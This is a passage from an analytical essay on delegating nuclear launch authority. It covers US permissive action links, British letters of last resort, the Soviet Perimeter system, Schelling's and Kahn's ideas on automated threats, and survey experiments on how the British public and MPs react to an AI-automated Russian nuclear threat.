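While these orders gave commanders authority, Kennedy's administration was limiting their physical ability to act with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. Early versions were simple combination locks, but later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The first worry was about allies. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describes a review for Kennedy that found the protection of weapons in American hands adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces. Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, and by August 1963 his staff were considering a lock for Minuteman,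 the main land-based missile. The 1962 and 1963 papers are both in President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

The Army accepted the locks first, because many of its weapons were in Europe, and the Air Force's bombs there received them in the 1960s. Strategic Air Command resisted for longer, and its bombers received locks mostly in the 1970s. Minuteman missiles had a coded launch control by then, but Blair, who had served in a Minuteman crew, later wrote that the command had set every code to zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy was last, and its missile submarines received a comparable device only in 1997, after the Clinton administration decided that their crews should need a code from outside.

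The locks did not end pre-delegation, but a general with authority to retaliate now also needed codes to do so if Washington was destroyed. If Blair is right that the authority lasted into the late 1980s, some commanders outside Washington must have held codes or been able to get them. In Peter Feaver's terms, the locks moved the balance towards "never", and giving codes to commanders moved it part of the way back. Leaders could now choose how many people had the means to launch, whereas Eisenhower had to trust the major at Kunsan to know his orders.

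### British commanders and the letters of last resort

Britain was much smaller than the United States and closer to Soviet missiles, so an attack could have destroyed its government within minutes. By 1962 the head of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command had authority to retaliate if nuclear weapons had exploded on Britain and he could not reach the prime minister or a deputy. This authority was evidently meant to ensure that Britain could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The government required an actual explosion, as Eisenhower did for retaliation, which protected against false radar alarms but not against an accidental explosion.

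In 1952 the American and British governments agreed that any emergency use of the American bomber bases in Britain would be a joint decision, and in June 1958 they set out the procedures each would follow before nuclear forces took off. Eisenhower's instructions made retaliation from friendly territory subject to such agreements, so on paper an American commander who had lost touch with Washington still needed British consent to use the bases.

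Britain has faced the same problem at sea since 1969, when the Royal Navy took over the main nuclear force from the bombers. To address it, each new prime minister handwrites four identical "letters of last resort", one for a safe on board each missile submarine. The captain opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor any chosen deputy is alive to give orders. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

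The prime minister reportedly has four main options for the letters: telling the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgment, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. An instruction to retaliate fixes the response in advance, so the captain decides only whether the conditions for it hold. If told to use his own judgment, he also decides whether to retaliate.

The test for opening the letter is closer to a rule a programmer could write. In the 1980s, captains could reportedly open it once all British naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours, and captains are said to check whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A captain who found the radio silent could look for an innocent explanation, such as a fault in his own receiver.

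The prime minister's letters help deter an attack in a way that Eisenhower's instructions did not, because their existence is public. Only the prime minister knows what they say, so an enemy has to allow for retaliation even if the letters forbid it. They are therefore meant to make the threat of retaliation believable, as well as to keep retaliation possible if an attack kills the country's leaders. They are not meant to speed up a launch, since a submarine can wait for days.

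The letters also remove almost all public blame. If a captain ever opens one, its author is probably dead, and nobody learns what an unopened letter said. A prime minister could use that privacy to leave the decision to the captain, and nobody can know whether any has. But the procedure also requires each prime minister to write an answer alone, which would be odd if the government's aim were to spare its leader the choice.

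Only private guilt remains. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said later that he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had lived afterwards. Denis Healey, one of the ministers chosen to make the decision if the prime minister was dead, said that he would not have retaliated.

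## The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared, as American and British leaders did, that a nuclear strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. All three countries relied on officers to retaliate in that case, but the Soviet Union also backed its officers with sensors and computers. Its system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985 and probably came closer to automating a nuclear launch than anything else a state is known to have built. Some of the people who knew it best say it spared leaders from having to decide within minutes whether a warning was real.

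Most of what is known about Perimeter comes from interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave after 1990. The most important source is Valery Yarynich, a colonel and communications expert who worked on the system in 1984. The American journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson both relied on him, so their agreement on a point does not independently confirm it.

### How Perimeter would have worked

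In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, explains how an attack would have changed that (Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). If satellites or radars signalled a missile attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the highest military headquarters, would set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals known as nuclear suitcases.

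The preliminary command opened the channels for a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to give that order under certain conditions, but it did not launch anything itself. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, after which the leaders could decide whether to retaliate.

Perimeter was for the case in which no leader was left to do so. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the steps:

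1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff's war room still work.
4. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody who could order retaliation is presumably alive.
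5. If the links are dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
6. If those officers decide to launch, command rockets take off and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that three or four officers would sit in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow and go through a checklist of three conditions: that the leadership had switched the system on, that the officers had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. In Thompson's version, the machine makes these checks instead of the officers.

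Soviet forces tested the chain on 13 November 1984. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the General Staff sent a coded message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message enabled the station to order a launch without further instructions. The station sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed it. One of those missiles then launched towards a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable.

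### The fully automatic version

Soviet engineers also designed a version that needed no officers. Viktor Surikov, the former deputy director of a missile research institute, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets by itself if light, seismic and radiation sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995).

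Surikov said his director and the senior party official for military industry had approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and nobody ever built the trigger.

Surikov gave no reason for the rejection, but others did. General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the General Staff, said the Soviets had looked into automatic systems and stopped work on them because they were "too dangerous and unreliable". Burr and Savranskaya (2009) quote him in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Hoffman also says the Soviets thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. Yarynich told Thompson the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs before 1985.

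In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) published an internal document from 1985 in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated this system in a crisis and told the enemy they had done so. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the leadership did not support the idea enough and that Soviet forces never operated in this way.

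Most of the known supporters of full automation worked in or oversaw the arms industry, while the known opponents were senior officers. The group is small, but this split fits Horowitz's expectation that armed forces want weapons they can control.

### Disagreement over how automatic it was

Korobushin's account contradicts this history, even though Surikov named him as the man who advised against the automatic trigger. In December 1992, nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that an existing system would launch every remaining missile if all the leaders and command centers were destroyed. A combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, he said the system was switched off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

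Vitalii Kataev, a former defence industry adviser to the party's Central Committee, gave a similar account. According to *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010), he described two ways to launch the command rockets. Leaders could order the launch themselves, or they could unblock a safety mechanism and leave the launch to the sensors.

The table compares the main accounts.

| Person | Date | What would happen once the system was on and contact with the leaders was lost |
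| --- | --- | --- |
| Korobushin | 1992 | Sensors would launch the command rockets with no human action |
| Blair | 1993 | A small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated" |
| Hoffman | 2009 | Officers would go through a checklist and could then launch |
| Yarynich, quoted by Thompson | 2009 | Officers could launch but did not have to |
| Podvig | 2025 | Somebody would still assess the situation, with an unknown degree of freedom |

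The disagreement is partly about what "automatic" refers to. Once a command rocket had sent its signal, missiles could launch without any action by their crews. Podvig thinks Blair confused this automatic launch with an automatic decision to launch. He describes Perimeter as simply a communication system, which living leaders could also use.

Belyakov's complaint is the best evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter. He wrote it in the year Perimeter entered service, and he would have had little reason to ask for an automatic system if the country had just acquired one. The interviews took place years later. Korobushin may have had a reason to exaggerate, since he was explaining why an American plan to attack Soviet leaders "would have been futile", and the record of his remarks comes from notes, not a recording.

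Blair's account is harder to dismiss, because he interviewed people who had designed and operated the system and American officials confirmed key details. The Independent reported that when he published it, other specialists thought it unlikely but not impossible. Blair's account doesn't necessarily conflict with Yarynich's. Officers with orders to turn a key whenever three lights came on would be carrying out a mechanical procedure, but they could still refuse. Yarynich stressed this to Thompson, saying that the people in the bunker "can—I would like to underline can—launch". Nobody has published the officers' instructions, so it is unclear whether they were supposed to use their judgment.

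### Sparing leaders a decision within minutes

Soviet leaders had good reason to think an attack might kill them quickly. In 1980 Jimmy Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials deliberately leaked that part, according to Hoffman. In December 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Hoffman says the Kremlin feared they could reach Moscow in 6 to 10 minutes, while Thompson gives 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. Korobushin boasted that Soviet forces could answer an intercontinental missile attack even if the leaders took more than 10 minutes to decide, but with the Pershings, 10 minutes might have been too long.

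Soviet designers conceived Perimeter in the 1970s, so the Pershings cannot have been the original reason for it, but they made its main attraction more obvious. A leader with only a few minutes to respond to a warning could switch the system on and, in Hoffman's words, "pass the decision about retaliation to somebody else" instead of ordering a launch himself.

Yarynich described the same benefit in an interview with Thompson in March 2009: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." He also said the purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". If radar picked up an ambiguous signal, perhaps from a flock of geese, leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because there would be revenge whatever happened.

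Hoffman describes relief for a leader who does not want to decide, while Yarynich and Zheleznyakov mostly describe a restraint on leaders who might decide too soon. Yarynich's remark about "unique responsibility" could mean either that no single person had to make the choice or that no single person had to answer for it.

Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders dreaded deciding whether to launch. General Igor Illarionov, a longtime aide to the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, recalled early work on a plan to retaliate before enemy warheads landed. In an interview printed in *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, he said that getting a decision from the top was one of the hardest problems, because Khrushchev and then Leonid Brezhnev "did not want to take on the personal responsibility" and a meeting of all the senior officials would have taken hours. During an exercise in 1972,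 Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. Burr and Savranskaya report a general's recollection that Brezhnev "trembled" when somebody then asked him to push a button, and checked that it was definitely an exercise.

This is unusually direct testimony that leaders wanted to avoid a launch decision, but it doesn't establish that they built Perimeter for that reason. Illarionov became Ustinov's aide only in 1965, after Khrushchev's fall, and Brezhnev died before Perimeter entered service. No Soviet document quoted in these accounts gives relief or restraint as the system's purpose. Yarynich was proud of the system, which he had helped to build, and may have preferred to remember it as a safeguard.

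Perimeter would also have been a poor way to avoid public blame. The officers in the bunker gained authority only if they had lost contact with the leadership, which in most cases would mean that the leaders were dead. A leader who survived with working communications still had to decide whether to retaliate, though he could wait until explosions had confirmed the attack instead of launching on an uncertain warning.

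Switching Perimeter on could still protect a leader if his generals accused him of hesitating. He could wait during a real attack and tell them that retaliation was certain anyway, whereas without the system, waiting might lose the country's chance to retaliate.

### How it could prevent a mistaken launch

In the earlier condition for launching on an alarm, p > W / (W + L), p is the chance that the attack is real, W the harm of a mistaken launch and L the harm of waiting during a real attack. Perimeter lowers L. If r is the chance that the system would retaliate after the leaders' deaths, and L consists entirely of losing the ability to retaliate, the leader should launch early only if

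p > W / (W + (1 − r)L)

Suppose the leader thinks that the two harms are equal. The table shows how sure he would need to be before launching.

| Chance that Perimeter would retaliate | How sure the leader must be that the attack is real |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

A leader who was 70% sure of an attack would therefore launch if he had no such system. If he had one he trusted to work nine times in ten, he would wait to see whether any warheads landed. Explosions on Soviet soil were much easier to confirm than distant launches, so the officers who took over the decision would have far better evidence than the leader had when he gave it up. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed American system, by contrast, could launch before any explosion.

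Yarynich's argument that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders depends on their trusting the system. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first if they saw an attack coming. But Podvig finds that Soviet planners had settled on retaliating after an attack and had considerable confidence that enough missiles would survive. In one document, they assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Surikov was right about the leaders, Perimeter would have restrained them much less than Yarynich thought.

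Guaranteed retaliation also does not restrain a leader who wants to launch early for another reason, such as destroying enemy missiles before they take off.

Cases in which Perimeter restrained anybody are hard to find. Thompson writes that it filled this restraining role well during the hottest days of the Cold War, but also that it came online only after some of the most dangerous years. It was not yet in service in September 1983, when Petrov judged the satellite alarm to be false. There is no public record of a leader switching it on in a real crisis.

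### How it could cause one

Perimeter reduces the total risk only if it prevents more mistaken launches than it causes. As a hypothetical example, suppose leaders would launch on 20 of every 1,000 serious false alarms without Perimeter, and on two with it. The system would then reduce the risk only if it caused fewer than 18 mistaken launches per 1,000 alarms. Blair considers the real risk of an accidental launch impossible to know, though he thinks it clearly rises in a crisis. RAND treats the system falsely indicating an attack as one of three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear war.

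An ordinary technical fault would probably not have caused a launch. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors and cut cables, but it would not produce the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion. When Thompson asked Yarynich about a combination of a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut, Yarynich replied that at least one person would still be there to stop a launch.

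A more serious problem is an attack that is real but small or accidental. If a single stray missile destroyed the General Staff and the Kremlin while Perimeter was on, all three conditions on Hoffman's checklist would be met. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile or even a single explosion, because they would have presumed an accident. Officers in a bunker with no link to Moscow would have had much more trouble telling an accident from the start of a full attack. They also could not have determined from their sensors which country had fired. The American Furtherance instructions had a similar fault until 1968.

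The officers might not have been much of a safeguard. Petrov could consult other evidence and report to his superiors, but these officers would have had no superiors to reach. Thompson points out that the person in charge might be a 25-year-old junior officer who had just seen evidence that everyone he knew was dead, and that soldiers learn to follow checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

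Switching the system on also removed some protection. The preliminary command made it physically possible to send a launch order, and leaders might have given that command fairly readily because it did not itself order a launch. Each ambiguous alarm could therefore leave Soviet forces closer to launching. According to one of Podvig's interviews, the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody could have tested whether they achieved that.

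### A deterrent that nobody knew about

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and so did Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time. The public learned of it mainly from Blair's 1993 article.

Secrecy made the system much less useful as a deterrent. An American president who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had a reason to try it in a crisis, and a system he did not know about could not deter him. Belyakov evidently saw this, since his proposal included notifying the enemy. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that Yarynich later called keeping the system secret "utter stupidity".

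Nobody has found a document that explains the secrecy. Hoffman suspects that the Soviets feared the United States would target the system if it knew about it. Thompson mentions the same fear but gives more weight to Yarynich and Zheleznyakov's explanation that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. The system could do that without any American knowing about it, so the secrecy is consistent with their account, but it is equally consistent with the Soviet military's habit of keeping almost everything secret, even from its own negotiators.

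### Perimeter today

Russian officials have said little about the system's current state. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the same forces, said in the military weekly *Zvezda* that the system was working and had been improved. He added that few missiles might be left for it to launch after an enemy's first strike.

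In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, brought up the "Dead Hand", a nickname for Perimeter, in an online argument with Donald Trump. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. Medvedev was making a public threat, so his remark is not evidence of the system's condition.

None of these statements makes clear whether officers would still make the final decision. In 2009, Yarynich was not sure whether they would use a button, a key or some other switch, because engineers kept upgrading the system.

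Russia's stated doctrine has allowed launch on warning of ballistic missiles since 2020, and the 2024 version also allows it on warning of a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. If Russian leaders actually planned to launch on warning, they would again have to decide within minutes, which is the pressure Perimeter was supposed to relieve. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same because Russia's geography still gives its leaders too little warning to rely on.

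## Giving up control to make a threat believable

In June 1959, 26 years before Perimeter entered service, Nikita Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, a former governor of New York, that Soviet missiles could destroy the American bases around the Soviet Union. "If you start a war, we may die but the rockets will fly automatically", he added, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union had an automatic system then, and Khrushchev may only have meant that officers would follow their orders. Either way, his boast addressed the problem that a leader who makes a nuclear threat may not want to carry it out.

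Suppose a leader threatens to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate. If that state ignores the threat, launching would be suicidal, so the leader would do better to back down. Both sides know this in advance, which makes the threat hard to believe. It is least believable when the leader wants to take something, such as a neighbour's territory, and has plenty left to lose. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change, but India fought anyway. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in 2017 that nuclear weapons are of little use beyond self-defence, because threats to use them for other purposes are so hard to believe.

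A leader may try to solve this problem by "tying hands", or limiting their own future choices so that others believe a threat or promise. Giving the launch decision to a machine would be an extreme way to do this.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would rather swerve than crash, but hopes the other will swerve first. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash.

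Few leaders would want to commit themselves that completely. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling described a milder method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows. The other person won't believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to, so the other has a reason to row. A state can create a risk of war that neither side fully controls by, for example, sending troops into a disputed area.

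Schelling also imagined something close to an automated launch system. A state sets down a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a known chance of starting a total war. The box runs until the enemy meets the state's demands, and the state cannot stop it. Schelling thought this tactic might be less risky the more automatic it was, because the enemy would have less reason to hold out and see whether the state lost its nerve.

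He argued that the chance of war should be no larger than necessary. An excessive threat does no harm if it works, since nobody has to carry it out. But it may fail because the threatener has misjudged the enemy or the enemy never received the message. It may also be carried out by accident, just as a dog that is readier to bite trespassers may be readier to bite passersby.

Suppose that yielding would cost the target of a threat 10, that war would cost it 1,000, and that q is the chance of war if it refuses. The target should yield if

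1,000q > 10, or q > 1%

A machine that was certain to launch would therefore create a chance of war 100 times as large as the threat requires. A leader could instead program a computer to launch with a probability of 2%. A human could not easily make the same threat, because even if a random draw called for war, the leader would still have to choose to launch. But it would be hard to convince an enemy that the computer's chance of launching was 2% and not zero.

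### Kahn's doomsday machine

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in a passage that Air Force Magazine later printed as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device deep underground, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the country.

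Kahn did not want anybody to build a doomsday machine. According to the Hudson Institute, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. Because nobody could stop the machine, it would be inexorable but not controllable. Kahn objected that if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and do so "too automatically". He thought most decision-makers would rather come close to surrendering, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

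Stanley Kubrick borrowed the doomsday machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, as Daniel Ellsberg recounts in an extract published by WTTW. In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling anyone, and a bomb from an American aircraft sets it off. A machine meant to make a threat believable by taking away a leader's control has to be public, unlike Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret.

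### An automated threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people how they would react to an automatic threat, whereas Schelling and Kahn had reasoned about how an enemy ought to react. They argue that the other ways of making a nuclear threat believable, such as announcing it publicly, putting weapons on high alert or giving launch authority to officers, all leave the final choice to a person. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter as saying that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

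The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the other NATO countries have promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In the first version, Putin would make the final decision. In the second, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second, the automated system is on.

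In Study 1, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public read about a Russian nuclear threat that was either automated or left to Putin to carry out. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's red line 12.3 percentage points higher. They were also less willing to cross it, and 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

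In Study 2, in February 2024, about 1,060 people answered the same questions, but the text they read left out the sentences on whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Study 3, in October 2024, used the wording of Study 2 with 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 members of the public | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public | Study 3: 117 MPs |
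| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Slightly lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The public results are good evidence that people find an automated threat more believable, at least when they know the system is on. The evidence that such a threat makes them back down is weaker, because that effect was significant in only one of the two public studies.

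Schwartz and Horowitz also expected an automated nuclear threat to make the public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons than an ordinary one would. In Study 1, they found no significant difference on any of these measures. They suggest that both kinds of threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little. A leader might therefore expect an automated threat to provoke no more rearmament than an ordinary one.

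An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports reactions to a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. In Study 1, 35% thought Russia would probably use nuclear weapons after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, making the threat explicit lowered support for crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it lowered support by another 0.18. On that measure, a leader could get about two-thirds of the combined effect by making the threat explicit, without building an automated system.

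### An excuse for backing down

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at nearly the same level whether Putin controlled the launch (38.5%) or a machine did (39.1%), yet their support for crossing the line was nine points lower when a machine was in control. In a sample of 117, that is a net change of only ten or eleven people, so the exact figure isn't very reliable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They may then have wanted to avoid the worst outcome, even though their best guess of its likelihood had not changed. Or MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated nuclear threat.

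In this second explanation, a threatened leader can use the enemy's machine as an excuse for backing down. Unlike the leaders in earlier sections, who might try to avoid blame by handing decisions to their own machines, this leader can't be accused by voters of installing the machine or giving up a judgment to it. The leader still decides whether to back down, but can say that the threat couldn't have been a bluff because no one in Moscow was left to decide against launching.

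An excuse could also explain why MPs became more willing to yield even though they did not find the threat more believable. In the illustration, if an excuse reduced the political damage from yielding enough to cut the total harm of yielding from 10 to 5, the target would yield at a 0.5% chance of war instead of 1%. A leader who foresaw this might automate a threat to make yielding easier for the other side, even if automation did not make the threat more believable.

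The three studies don't test either explanation directly. Asking MPs how they would vote in public and in a secret ballot would help test them, because an excuse is much less useful if voters never learn how anybody voted. Whether voters would accept the excuse is also uncertain, because the results among the public were mixed.

### What the threatener would gain

An automated threat has to be worth its risks to the leader who makes it. Let g be the increase in the chance of winning a prize, V the value of the prize, W the cost of war and a the added risk of an accidental war. Counting only the risk of accidents, automating pays if

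gV > aW

Suppose, generously, that the nine-point fall in MPs' support meant governments would yield nine percentage points more often. If the prize is worth 10, the expected gain is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. If war would mean a loss of 1,000 for the threatener, an added risk of accidental war above 0.9 / 1,000 = 0.09% outweighs that gain.

To meet that standard in a 30-day crisis, a system could average no more than about one mistaken launch in every 91 years of operation. Cold War warning systems gave a serious false alarm about once a decade. A machine that launched on such alarms would have roughly a 0.8% chance of a mistaken launch in 30 days, about nine times the limit. The risk could be higher in a crisis like the one over Estonia, because NATO aircraft would be flying nearby and the machine would have to tell patrols from attacks.

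Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could help the threatener by persuading the target to back down. But this works only if backing down ends the danger. Schelling's black box stops once the enemy complies. In the Estonian scenario, the machine is supposed to keep NATO out, so Russia would probably leave it on as long as NATO might intervene. NATO would then face the risk of an accident whether or not it respected the red line.

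Accidents are also the smaller part of the risk. Suppose the target would yield to a human-controlled threat 50% of the time and to an automated one 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, the target would cross the line and the machine would launch. If that meant war, the expected loss would be 0.41 × 1,000 = 410, against a gain of 0.9. Even if the enemy's response were limited and the threatener lost only 50, the expected loss would be 20.5. A leader who was bluffing could back down in those cases and lose little. If the loss from war is 1,000, automating would be better than bluffing only if the target yielded more than 99.5% of the time.

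The results in Britain were far from that. In Study 1, between 42% and 47% of people still supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version they read. A leader would therefore do much better to persuade the enemy that a machine was in control than to put one in control, so the enemy has good reason to doubt any such claim.

### Whether outsiders could check

The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that confirming this in reality would be extremely hard. A state would be very reluctant to show an enemy its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Schelling had noticed the same dilemma in threats generally, since the evidence that proves a threat may also help the enemy defeat it. Inspecting the code would not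 settle the matter either, because the state could install different software afterwards.

A demonstration can show that a system works, but not that it is switched on during a particular crisis. A state might also have to explain what it was demonstrating, since the Soviet test of Perimeter in 1984 seemed unremarkable to the Americans who tracked it.

Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader's claim to have automated nuclear launch decisions would be more believable in some circumstances. A leader who was losing a war might seem desperate enough to do it, and an autocrat who distrusted his officers might seem to prefer a machine anyway. A public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm the claim. A leader who had been caught bluffing before would be harder to believe.

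They also argue that a target may back down even if it isn't sure the system exists. How sure it must be depends on the stakes. In the illustration, the target yields if the chance of war is above 1%, so a 5% suspicion that the machine is on would be enough. But a 5% suspicion that the leader is reckless would work equally well without a machine.

For a case like Estonia, 1% is probably too low. Somebody who thinks there is a 39% chance of a nuclear strike and still supports crossing the line must regard abandoning Estonia as at least 39% as bad as the strike, so a 5% suspicion would not change that person's mind. An automated threat would therefore need much better evidence when the target cares a great deal about what it is defending, which is also when an ordinary threat is most likely to fail.

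### Whether an override undoes the threat

A leader who automated a launch would probably want some way to cancel it. For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about a computer making the final decision because a real system might well have an override. The effect on people's willingness to cross the line was then no longer significant. The difference between the two studies could be chance, but it is what the theory of tying hands would predict. If the enemy crosses the line, a leader with an override faces the original problem again, because canceling the launch would be better than starting a suicidal war.

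Even with an override, however, an automated system differs from human control because it launches the missiles unless somebody intervenes, and that person might be asleep, cut off or too slow. Suppose the leader would always try to cancel, but the attempt would fail 2% of the time. Crossing the line would then carry a 2% chance of war for both the target and the leader, enough to make the target yield in the illustration. This would be a threat that leaves something to chance, and a far smaller threat than a machine nobody could stop.

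A leader could also build a reliable override and deny that it existed. But the engineers who built it and the officers who would operate it would know, and any of them might talk. Even without a leak, the enemy would have reason to suspect an override, because a leader would be foolish not to have one. The leader would struggle to dispel that suspicion, since it is nearly impossible to prove that a large computer system contains no hidden way to stop it.

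That suspicion is most dangerous when it is wrong. If a leader really had given up control but the enemy assumed there was an override, the enemy might cross the line expecting the leader to cancel the launch, and nobody could stop it.

### Whether rivals would copy it

Kahn imagined a second device, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", to deter acts less serious than a nuclear attack. The United States would write a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, and a computer that followed world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and the two countries to race to publish their codes first. The codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building such a machine.

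In the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel helps only the driver who does it first. If both drivers do it, they crash. A leader who expected a rival to automate would therefore have a reason to switch on a system before engineers had finished testing it. Timing would also matter if Russian troops were already in Estonia when NATO responded with a machine set to launch whenever they were there. The machine would launch at once unless its designers had allowed time for a withdrawal.

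Rivals could have a reason to automate too, even if both sides would end up worse off. Suppose the earlier gain of 0.9 comes at the rival's expense, and the two gains cancel out if both sides automate. Suppose also that each machine adds a 0.05% risk of accidental war, and that this risk amounts to a loss of 0.5 for each side. The table counts only these gains and losses, and leaves out the much larger loss from a threat that fails.

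| Who automates | Result for the first state | Result for its rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first state | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Both | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The first state gains by automating alone. Its rival then loses less by copying it (1.0) than by refusing (1.4), so both automate and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

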